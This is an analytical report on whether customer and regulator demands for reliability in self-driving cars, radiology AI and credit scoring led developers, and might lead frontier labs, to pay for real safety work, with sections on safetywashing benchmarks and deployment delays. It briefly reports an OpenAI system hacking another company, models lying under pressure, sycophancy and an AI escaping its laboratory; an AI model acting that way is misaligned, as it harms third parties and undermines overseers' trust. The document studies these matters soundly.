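# When Demands for Reliability Slowed AI Deployment, and Whether They Paid for Safety Work

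## The claim that AI must be made safe before it can be sold

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that drive cars, read medical scans and estimate who will repay a loan all worked in demonstrations well before most customers used them. A common explanation is that nobody wanted to rely on a machine that might fail. Some people find this encouraging, because if customers and regulators reject a system until it rarely fails, companies have to make their systems safe before they can sell them, and the pursuit of profit will pay for AI safety. Many people who worry about AI expect competition to have the opposite effect, leading companies to release systems early to avoid falling behind their rivals.

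The disagreement matters most for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the optimists are right, governments and charities can leave much of the work of making those models safe to the labs, which will have a commercial reason to do it. If they are wrong, anyone who relies on the market to get this work done will act too late.

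Customers, regulators, insurers or the public make a *reliability demand* when they insist that nobody use a system until it fails rarely enough or can be checked well enough. Systems for driving, radiology and credit scoring have all faced such demands, so we can examine how their developers responded.

### Reliability, safety and liability

Reliability is how rarely a system fails at its task, and safety is how little harm it does. The two often go together, but a system can have one without the other. A self-driving car that braked for every object it could not classify would hurt few people, but it would exasperate its passengers. A program that marked every mammogram as suspicious would miss no cancers, but no radiologist would use it. Conversely, a credit-scoring model may predict repayment very accurately and still turn people away on grounds that the law forbids.

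Customers mostly pay for reliability, so the optimistic claim holds only if their money also pays for safety. It largely does for self-driving cars, because driving failures tend to cause collisions. The overlap between reliability and safety is much harder to estimate for a general-purpose model that writes software and operates other people's computers, and much of the dispute is about its size.

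Under product liability law, the maker or seller of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, often even if no one was careless. The injured person normally has to show the defect, though courts sometimes let a case reach a jury on evidence of the malfunction alone. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar rule in negligence suits over AI models. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, but it has an equally good reason to arrange for someone else to pay.

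Driving, radiology and credit make good test cases because developers there faced *gatekeepers*, bodies with the power to say no. A licensing agency can take a driverless car off the road, a hospital can decline to buy a program that reads scans, and a bank supervisor can object to a lending model. Each field also had a *fallback human*, a driver, doctor or loan officer who already did the job and could stay on to catch the machine's errors. This person gives the developer a cheap extra layer of safety and someone convenient to blame. The three fields are also useful to compare because their demands differed. Passengers want few crashes, doctors want evidence that a program helps patients, and a lender may have to explain a refusal to the applicant. If all three demands led to the same response, the kind of demand probably had little to do with it.

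### Who has made the claim

The boldest version of this claim comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI. *Want to win the AGI race?*, which Aschenbrenner wrote in March 2023, was addressed to readers who cared about beating China or building great products and had no particular interest in safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Aschenbrenner argued that the "binding constraint" on deploying it "could well be" the developer's ability to align it, meaning to get it to do what people intend. A lab might have the chips, the data and a capable model, and still be unable to release the model because it could not align it.

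Aschenbrenner expected the pressure for safety to come less from shoppers than from newspapers, employees, company boards, legislators and the national security establishment, all of whom would react strongly once AGI looked near. He compared this to Covid. In February 2020 he despaired that American society was ignoring the virus, and within weeks the country had locked down. A lab that wanted to release a system widely believed to have a 10% chance of destroying humanity would be like a company submitting a drug with that risk to the Food and Drug Administration. The argument also applies to risks short of catastrophe. Aschenbrenner doubted that a lab could deploy a future "GPT-7" throughout the economy if it could not reliably keep the model from breaking the law.

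Aschenbrenner's thesis demands evidence of good behaviour as much as good behaviour itself. He wanted a solution clear enough for a consensus that it works, since "probably not" is a poor answer to the question of whether a superhuman system will run amok. The thesis also doesn't require certainty that misalignment will block deployment. Aschenbrenner remarked in a footnote that if it does so in only half of the possible futures, alignment is already enormously valuable commercially. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would earn $10 billion and that there is an even chance of a barrier which only an alignment solution can lift. The solution is then worth up to $5 billion to the lab before anyone knows whether the barrier will appear.

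Aschenbrenner conceded that the public response would probably be clumsy and might be "totally ineffectual". Ineffectual caution would weaken the thesis, but excessive caution would not, since it makes a convincing solution more valuable.

*New article from Oren Etzioni* (Englander, 2020) contains an earlier and more modest version of the claim. It summarises a February 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review* about signs that superintelligence was near, written by Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for AI. Englander adds in brackets that by the time fully self-driving cars and AI doctors are in practical use, developers "will have already had to solve more limited versions of AI safety".

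A self-driving car in heavy snow might face one of those limited versions, because it will meet objects that it cannot identify and still have to act. No engineer can list every such object beforehand, so the developer has to build a system that behaves tolerably in conditions unlike those of its training. A company has to solve some of this safety problem to sell rides at all. Englander cautioned that whether the solutions would carry over to AGI is a separate debate, and that safety concerns might prevent developers from deploying the capability even if they reached it.

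In the article that *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces with a critic's replies, Etzioni treats self-driving cars and AI doctors as canaries in a coal mine. He argues that their arrival will signal that human-level AI is on its way, and that people will then have "ample time" to design off-switches. He therefore puts safety work for advanced AI after the cars and the doctors, whereas Englander thinks some of it has to come first. The critic replies that if the canaries signal that human-level AI is close, there will not be ample time. Etzioni also says talk of superintelligence distracts from the present-day problem of discrimination in credit scoring.

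Companies have made this claim about themselves. Time's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) described Anthropic as betting that safety can be a winning strategy, and reported chief executive Dario Amodei's view that the way the company competes can start a "race to the top" in which rivals have to match its safety. A later profile in Fortune used the heading "Safety leads to sales". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have drawn a similar lesson from how self-driving firms have fared.

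Cleo Nardo, in a short forum post, separated the market's part in this from two things that people tend to mix up with it. Nardo was asking how AI might turn out aligned "by default", without any effort beyond the usual, and distinguished three theses:

- Ordinary techniques for training and deploying AI are enough. Nardo's credence, or degree of belief, was about 15%.
- Ordinary techniques fall short, but companies competing to sell useful, reliable and harmless products solve alignment as a by-product, with no government intervention. About 30%.
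- Market incentives fall short too, but familiar regulation, such as liability law, safety standards and audits, closes the gap. About 20%.

That leaves about 35% for worlds that need something more unusual. The four figures add up to 100%, so the 30% is best read as the chance that the market makes the difference, and the combined chance that techniques or markets suffice is 45%. Nardo called the numbers rough and the categories blurred, but they still make the market the most likely single source of a default solution. People who build AI have a reason not to let it kill them even if they have nothing to sell, so the 30% has to come from something that customers add.

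Aschenbrenner's argument fits mostly under the third thesis in Nardo's scheme, since much of the pressure would come from the state. Demands for reliability can come from the market or the state, and in driving, radiology and credit they came from both. Anyone who attributes a safety improvement to the market therefore has to check which of the two was pressing for it.

### The argument in five premises

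These statements leave several steps unspoken. By *safety work*, below, is meant spending or effort that lowers the chance or severity of harm, or that produces evidence by which outsiders can judge it. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Unreliability holds back deployment.
2. The delay makes safety work worth paying for.
3. Developers cannot meet the demand more cheaply by moving liability to someone else or by advertising.
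4. The safety work reaches the failures that matter most.
5. Frontier labs stand where the developers in these sectors stood.

It follows that reliability demands will lead frontier labs to pay for the safety work that matters most. The record of the three sectors bears directly on the first four premises, but only by comparison on the fifth. If the fifth is false, we could learn little about OpenAI from the history of cars and scans.

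Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, stated premise 1 to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Aguirre said the primary barrier to wider adoption of AI is that people do not trust these systems or feel that they can rely on them. The premise would be doubtful if deployment had stalled for other reasons, such as systems costing more than the workers they replaced or hospitals not being reimbursed for using them. It would also be doubtful if customers had bought large numbers of systems they knew failed often, or if failure rates had fallen a long way without any change in sales. The testimony also suggests a possible problem with the next step of the argument. Aguirre blamed the distrust on developers who build one system to do everything, when they could build tools for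 particular purposes and test them properly. If distrust loses developers so many sales, it is odd that they have not already made this change.

Premise 2 depends on whether safety work is profitable for the developer. Let *D* be the profit that a developer loses to the delay, *q* the chance that safety work would end the delay, and *C* the cost of the work. The work is profitable if *qD* is greater than *C*. If it isn't, the developer may leave the market, move to an easier use or wait. Evidence would count against the premise if it showed that firms whose deployment had stalled cut their safety staff or closed, or that they spent a good deal on safety but would have spent the same without any reliability demand.

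A 2026 post, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, applies this reasoning to frontier labs. In its simplified model, commercial incentives determine how much a lab spends on safety, and outsiders who pay for similar work mostly replace what the lab would soon have done itself. The post holds that these incentives used to be weak and became much stronger after the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI system hacked another company. It also describes a feedback loop in which visible failures raise alarm, alarm raises spending, and successful spending prevents the failures that kept people alarmed. If that is right, a rise in safety spending after an accident is weak evidence of a lasting change, and the firm's spending some years later is better evidence.

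The argument needs premise 3 because even when safety work is profitable, a developer may profit more from another way of getting its product to market. In another invented example, a delay costs a developer $1 billion. Safety work costs $300 million and has a 60% chance of ending the delay, for an expected gain of $300 million. A contract that makes the customer responsible for accidents costs $20 million in legal fees and discounts and has a 40% chance, for an expected gain of $380 million. If the developer chooses only one, it chooses the contract. Developers can also do this kind of *liability shifting* through product design, for instance by requiring a driver to watch the road at all times. Another substitute is *safety marketing*, meaning claims of safety that outsiders cannot check or that the evidence does not support. Premise 3 would be refuted if deployment resumed after a new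 contract or marketing campaign and the system failed as often as before.

The most serious failures differ by field. In driving the worst failure is a death, in radiology a missed cancer or a needless operation, and in credit an unlawful refusal repeated across thousands of applicants. For frontier labs it can be far larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus for selling shares to the public. Premise 4 would be hard to defend if developers in the three sectors had worked on the frequent and embarrassing failures but neglected the rare and severe ones, or if their tests had missed failures that appeared only in use. For the labs, the premise depends largely on whether the worst failures are of the same kind as the everyday ones. The commentator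 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the same prospectus treats alignment problems as mostly prosaic. If they are, the work that stops a model from deleting a customer's files may also help prevent worse failures.

The comparison with frontier labs in premise 5 would weaken if the labs had no gatekeeper able to stop a release, or no fallback human able to follow what their models do. It would also weaken if most of the harm fell on people who never bought the product, because they have no purchases to withdraw. Timing could be decisive. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, observed that a car with a faulty brake line endangers the public only when someone drives it on the road, whereas an advanced AI system may do serious harm while its developer is still building and testing it. Customers can keep an unsafe car off the road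 by refusing to buy it, but refusing to buy an AI model does nothing about one that has already escaped the laboratory.

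## How to tell safety work from liability shifting and safety marketing

Safety work, liability shifting and safety marketing can each restart a stalled deployment, and outsiders often can't tell which one they are seeing. If a company announces a safety team and new contract terms for its customers in the same week and sales then recover, the sales figures won't show which change brought customers back.

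Some notation helps to separate the three responses. Let *p* be the chance that a single use of the system causes harm and *H* the average cost of that harm, so the expected harm per use is *pH*. Let *f* be the fraction of this cost that the developer pays, and *b* customers' and regulators' estimate of *pH*.

- Safety work lowers *p* or *H*, or produces evidence that brings *b* closer to *pH*.
- Liability shifting lowers *f*.
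- Safety marketing lowers *b* without supporting evidence that outsiders can check.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a self-driving car has a one-in-a-million chance per trip of a crash costing $5 million. The expected harm is $5 a trip. Better braking that halves the chance of a crash reduces the expected harm to $2.50. A contract under which the fleet operator pays 80% of claims cuts the developer's cost to $1 a trip, but the operator pays the other $4. An advertisement may convince passengers that the expected harm is 50 cents when it is still $5.

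One decision can fall under more than one of these definitions, because it can have several effects. A contract that makes a hospital pay for a program's mistakes shifts liability, but it may also reduce expected harm by leading the hospital to train its doctors better. *Beware safety-washing*, a forum post, warns that safety marketing creates a false sense of security and weakens a company's incentive to reduce the harm itself.

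Researchers on workplace safety use the phrase "safety work" differently from this report. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, apply it to whatever an organisation does mainly to manage safety, which they distinguish from preventing injury. They argue that such work is primarily a performance, which may or may not stop anyone from getting hurt. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety to others, and often could not state an objective for their work. A department like that may do no safety work under the definition used here, so the size of a company's safety team is weak evidence of how much safety work it does.

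### Five tests

Five questions help to classify what a firm did:

1. Did the measured risk fall, on data that an outsider can check?
2. Did the firm give up speed, function or sales for it?
3. Would it be worth doing if no customer saw it?
4. Did it outlast the pressure?
5. Would it have happened anyway?

A checkable fall in measured risk deserves the most weight, because reducing risk is nearly the definition of safety work. But it is hard to show when the worst harms are rare. Suppose human drivers kill someone once in every 100 million miles, and a company reports a million miles without a death. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would still have about a 90% chance of producing that record. To show a fall in risk, the company needs far more miles, or a count of less serious crashes that are frequent enough to compare and plausibly rise and fall with fatal ones.

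Giving something up is good evidence that a firm means what it says, but plenty of real safety work costs a firm nothing on balance, as when better brakes help sell cars. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* argues that alignment research is probably key to keeping a competitive edge, and if that is right, some of the most useful work would involve no sacrifice. A firm can also make a sacrifice just to limit its liability, as when it leaves a profitable market for fear of lawsuits.

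One way to catch marketing is to ask whether a measure would still be worth taking if no customer saw it. This question needs some care with audits and published test results, which are useful only if other people read them. A good audit still passes, because a regulator or an insurer would want it even if it never appeared in a sales brochure.

To see whether a measure outlasts the pressure, we can look at the years after a regulator lifts a suspension or newspapers lose interest. A firm may have a good reason to drop a precaution, such as removing the human driver because the car no longer needs one, so we should check whether the risk went back up.

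A firm's work is *additional* if the firm would not have done it without the demand for reliability. Whether the work is additional determines whether the demand deserves credit for it, but does not distinguish safety work from marketing or liability shifting. Nobody can observe what the firm would otherwise have done, so the best available evidence is usually its earlier plans or the conduct of similar firms that faced less pressure.

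### Hard cases

Many developers confine self-driving cars to streets they have mapped in detail. This restriction counts as safety work because it reduces crashes, outsiders can count those crashes, and the company gives up all fares outside the mapped area. It counts even though nobody has learned how to make a car cope with an unfamiliar street. But it isn't enough to support the optimistic argument about frontier labs, because restricting where a product operates produces no technique that anyone else can use.

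A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Uber published a framework for one covering its self-driving cars. A framework sets out the claims a developer would have to establish, so outsiders can learn from it what the developer considers important, but not how often its cars crash. The document becomes evidence when the developer adds the test results, including the bad ones. Even an unpublished safety case can reduce harm if engineers discover while writing it that they can't support a claim, and then fix the car.

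Logs are harder to classify. A company might record the last thirty seconds before every crash so that its lawyers can prove the driver ignored a warning. The purpose is to shift liability, but the same recording could help an engineer learn why the car failed to brake. Their classification depends on who sees the recordings and whether the developer changes anything after looking at them. If only the lawyers ever open the files, the logs lower *f* without changing *pH*.

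Lenders who must give reasons for refusing credit can buy tools that generate explanations. Suppose a tool gives "too little credit history" as the reason when a longer history would not have changed the model's decision. The lender may have satisfied the rule, but applicants are as likely as before to be refused unlawfully, and the regulator has a misleading explanation of the refusal. This counts as safety marketing, although it is aimed at a regulator rather than a buyer. An outsider with access to the model could show that the explanation is false by changing the stated factor and rerunning the application.

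Accepting liability is the opposite of shifting it. It isn't itself safety work, because it doesn't change the car, but it can make safety work profitable. In the example above, suppose the better brakes cost $1 a trip. A developer that pays only 20% of claims would save 50 cents a trip by fitting them, so it has no financial reason to do so. If it pays all the claims, it saves $2.50 a trip, which is more than the brakes cost. It might still prefer to insure itself and raise fares, so we need to check what it did after accepting liability.

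### The share of spending and the amount

Companies often describe their commitment to safety as a share of their budget or staff, but that share can rise while the amount of safety work falls. Suppose a firm spends $100 million a year, including $10 million on safety. A regulator stops its product, and the firm raises the safety share from 10% to 15%. If its total spending falls to $80 million, safety spending rises to $12 million. If the total falls to $50 million, safety spending falls to $7.5 million, though the firm can still truthfully say that safety's share of its budget has grown.

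Safety spending rises only if the new total budget divided by the old one is greater than safety's old share divided by its new share. Here the threshold is 10/15, so safety spending grows only if the firm keeps more than two-thirds of its budget. A reliability demand severe enough to change a firm's priorities may also cut its budget by more than a third.

In a fast-growing company, safety spending can rise even as its share of total spending falls. If total spending goes from 100 to 1,000 while the safety share drops from 10% to 5%, safety spending rises from 10 to 50. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the company bought with the other 950. The amount determines how many tests a firm can run and how many researchers it can hire, while the share roughly indicates whether safety is keeping pace with everything else. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* sets a relative goal,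 which is to increase the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. That ratio would also increase if both slowed down and capability slowed more.

Both figures depend on what the company chooses to count as safety, and it has a good deal of room to choose.

### When capability gains pass for safety gains

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far published AI safety tests measure anything other than capability, meaning how well a model performs across a wide range of tasks. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting work as safety research when it does not improve safety more than it improves the system's other properties. The term is narrower than safety marketing.

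The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models of the time, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics problems and exam questions. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation and gave each model one capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

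| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
| GCG attacks | Resists computer-generated attempts to bypass its safeguards | −28.4% |
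| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore tracked capability as closely as an ordinary capability test did, and a lab could have raised its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. In biosecurity, more capable models tended to be more dangerous.

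Research on calibration shows how a gain in accuracy can be mistaken for safety progress. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right, which helps a doctor decide when to overrule it. A common measure, the Brier score, combines calibration error with a second quantity that improves as a model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. A company could therefore report a much better Brier score without improving its model's calibration.

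Ren and colleagues name public relations as one cause of safetywashing, and think companies do more of it under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. If they are right, the demand meant to fund safety work also gives companies more reason to imitate it. Their claim about companies is a judgement, since they measured benchmarks and did not study what companies do under pressure.

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, drew the practical conclusion that researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve. Two readers raised objections in the comments. One, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if its scores rise a lot with capability, and a correlation does not show how much they rise. The other, shash42, noted that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more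 safety work done on them, so a high correlation might partly reflect real safety work. adamk largely agreed with both, and accepted that the correlations need not hold for later models.

The second objection limits what the study can establish about any one company. A safety score that tracks capability may reflect a real fall in risk, but it can't show that the developer did anything for safety beyond building a better model. The improvement may well have happened without any separate safety work.

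Later studies have found that some safety properties can be measured separately from general capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model states under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, and counts a contradiction as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but, if anything, less honest (−59.9%). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks on the same subject often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked reasoning ability more closely than other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

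Some safety scores are easy to get without any understanding of safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, ahead of five of the 21 real models with usable results. Wang and colleagues also found that an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared when they tested 18, which they give as a reason to be careful with correlations from small samples.

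Poor benchmark scores don't prove that a company neglects safety either. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study of people who build safety benchmarks, participants reported that industry practitioners also run safety evaluations that don't use benchmarks. Outsiders have little way to judge that work unless the company publishes it.

### Whether the motive matters

Many people in the field would reject separating safety from capability, because they count a gain in reliability as a gain in safety, whatever the company was after. OpenAI calls it a "false dichotomy" to discuss the two separately, and says its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, considers alignment research simply capabilities research. He compares it to aviation, where engineers patch one small problem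 after another without a grand theory of why planes crash. *Alignment and capabilities* notes that if an aligned system is one that does what its owner intends, a chess program that wins more games is better aligned as well as more capable.

Much of this is right. Avoiding a collision protects a pedestrian equally well whether the company was motivated by ethics or by its share price, and the definition of safety work above does not mention motives.

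The size of the gains is a bigger problem for this view. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years and found that accuracy had improved much more than reliability. By reliability they meant consistent, predictable performance that holds up under small changes to the task. The reliability gains were small, although the newest models broke fewer rules. The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They also warned that an agent can be perfectly consistent while pursuing goals its user never intended.

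More reliable systems also get more use. If the expected harm per trip halves and the number of trips quadruples, total harm doubles. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) makes a similar claim about AI models, that they are better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

A company's motive helps predict what it will do next. If it improves reliability because customers complain about failures, it has little commercial reason to look for failures they never notice, or to keep improving once the complaints stop.

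## How far reliability, rather than cost or law, delayed deployment

We can test whether unreliability holds back deployment by asking how many more customers and gatekeepers would have used each system if they had all trusted it from the start.

Reliability and cost are hard to separate, because unreliability often appears in the accounts as a cost. A buyer who would have to pay for both a machine and someone to watch it may well say they rejected the machine because it was too expensive.

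### Driving

In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had been more restrained in March 2018, when it announced a deal for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars that it expected to provide about a million trips a day. In October 2026 Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its busiest month in California was September 2026, when it gave 1.53 million driverless rides, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

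The price of the cars can't explain much of the delay in the years when every car still carried a trained operator. Suppose, with invented figures, that sensors and computers add $100,000 to the price of a car that works 300 days a year for five years, or about $67 a day. An operator who earns $20 an hour costs $320 for a 16-hour day. Until a company trusts its car enough to remove the operator, its taxi costs more to run than an ordinary one, even if the sensors are free.

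The time spent on mapping is also partly due to unreliability, but mapping no longer seems to delay Waymo much. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that the company was adding all of that area within a week, though preparing those streets presumably took much longer.

### Why proof takes so long

A self-driving car may be safe enough years before anyone can show that it is. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. It started from the best case, in which the cars kill no one during the test.

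Let *r* be the rate of deaths per mile that the cars must not exceed. If their true rate is *r*, the chance that they drive *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *c* that the true rate is no higher than *r*, we need enough miles for that chance to fall to 1 − *c*. Because *r* is tiny, the answer is very nearly

*n* = −ln(1 − *c*) / *r*

Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the human rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

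All this would show only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Showing that they are better takes far longer, unless the company counts events that are more common than deaths:

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
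| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row also assumes that the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% better than people at avoiding deaths, the company would need to drive them 215 billion miles.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other evidence, such as simulations and pilot studies. By 2026, Waymo was driving 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, Waymo would drive 161 million miles in ten months and 275 million in under a year and a half, but 11 billion would take 55 years.

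Requiring statistical proof about deaths would therefore have kept robotaxis off the road indefinitely, but American regulators did not require it. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, when it had driven far fewer than 275 million miles. The difficulty of proof probably still slowed deployment, since developers and officials had to decide without good figures and had reason to be careful, but companies never had to reach a fixed number of miles.

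### After the driver left the car

Cost explains more of the delay once a company can run its cars without an operator. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up for access in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo began to let them in, which brought its service to 14 cities. Waymo lacked cheap cars more than it lacked willing riders. *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) describes its switch from modified Jaguars to a more cost-effective vehicle, the Ojai, of which it had about 300 in commercial service that August. Miles driven without a passenger also cost money, and Hubbard found that they made up nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in California.

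Waymo has since borrowed $5 billion for expansion and, according to press reports that Stumpf cites, plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. It had the same number in mind in 2018. Waymo would be unlikely to plan a fivefold increase in its fleet if it expected passengers or regulators to reject its cars.

Reliability still matters, however. Regulators have ordered Uber, Cruise and Waymo to halt some or all of their driving at different times, in each case after a crash or other dangerous driving. These interruptions were related to reliability even though they came through legal orders. A company may also expand slowly because it fears losing a permit after one bad crash, and outsiders can't easily distinguish that caution from a shortage of cars.

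### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and he wanted hospitals to stop training them (Kawthalkar quotes the full forecast in *Should I have become a radiologist?*). A radiology teacher told Orenstein, in *Assessing AI*, that trainees began to ask their teachers whether this was true.

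The forecast combined a claim about accuracy with a conclusion about jobs. Hospitals have bought a lot of imaging software since then but are still short of radiologists. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) summarises a vendor's report that hospitals are buying AI to cope with the shortage, not to replace radiologists. We therefore have to explain both why programs that assist radiologists spread more slowly than their makers hoped and why programs that replace them have hardly spread at all.

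Surveys show growing use of assisting programs, though they count different things. In 2020 about 30% of the American radiologists who answered a survey by their professional college used AI, according to Health Imaging. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) gives a figure of 44% for a 2022 survey of 491 people who worked in American health care. Poon, Lemak and colleagues' *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025) found that 38 of 42 American non-profit health systems (90%) had deployed imaging AI by late 2024, 17 of them fully. A health system could count as a user if it ran one program in a few places, so the rise from 44% to 90% exaggerates the change. *Mind the gap* (2026) puts active use among European radiologists at 48%.

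People gave different reasons for holding back. Ridley reports in *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?* that 80% of those who did not use AI in the 2020 survey saw no benefit in it. Most users found its performance inconsistent. Ridley puts their share at 94%, while the researchers quoted by Health Imaging put it at 73%. About 95% of users would not trust a program to run on its own, yet most were satisfied with the programs they had.

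In Pew's survey two years later, users and non-users both named high costs and the need for a return on investment most often, ahead of the software's performance. When Poon and colleagues asked about health AI of all kinds in 2024, 77% of health systems cited immature tools as a significant barrier, while 47% cited finances and 40% cited regulatory uncertainty. "Immature" might mean inaccurate, or it might mean that a tool does not work with the hospital's other software. AuntMinnieEurope's *Which radiology AI tools are the Dutch using clinically?* reports that costs and IT difficulties were the major obstacles in the Netherlands.

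A European survey from 2022 comes closest to separating reliability from other causes of delay. Most respondents considered the algorithms generally reliable, but only a minority had seen their department's workload fall, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Europe lags behind on clinical implementation of AI*. A radiologist who must read every scan anyway saves little time by having a program read it first, however good the program is. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology*, which reports the survey, warns that respondents probably had a special interest in AI, so they may have been easier to please than their colleagues.

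Among hospitals that used programs cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Pew found that 27% had piloted none of them before using them widely, and 23% did no monitoring afterwards. If doubts about reliability had been the main reason hospitals did not buy, we would expect the buyers to have checked more carefully. Perhaps they trusted the FDA, or relied on their radiologists to catch the mistakes. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about a program that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only 32% agreed that it correctly identifies most cases, and two of the 65 trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. A practice can deploy a program that its own doctors do not much trust if a human is there as a fallback.

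The law did not keep programs that assist radiologists off the market. The FDA had authorised 778 AI devices for radiology by February 2025. Fear of lawsuits may even have increased demand for them. According to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), emergency and primary care doctors order scans partly to reduce their own legal risk. Radiologists then have more scans to read, and hospitals turn to AI to keep up. Payment seems to matter more than the law. The vendor's report in Imaging Technology News finds that reimbursement determines which imaging tools become widely used.

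### Five tools in one hospital

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf watched radiology managers at a large American hospital make decisions, rather than only asking for their reasons. From January to November 2019, they attended 31 meetings, conducted 22 interviews and followed the evaluation of five AI tools from start to finish. One tool outlined brain tumours, one estimated the age of a child's bones, one sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and two looked for breast cancer, one on mammograms and the other on ultrasound images. Only the ultrasound tool came from a commercial vendor.

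All five had impressive published results. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen abnormal scan higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program would have an AUC of 1.0. The bone-age tool had a reported AUC of 0.989, and the mammogram tool scored 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists scored.

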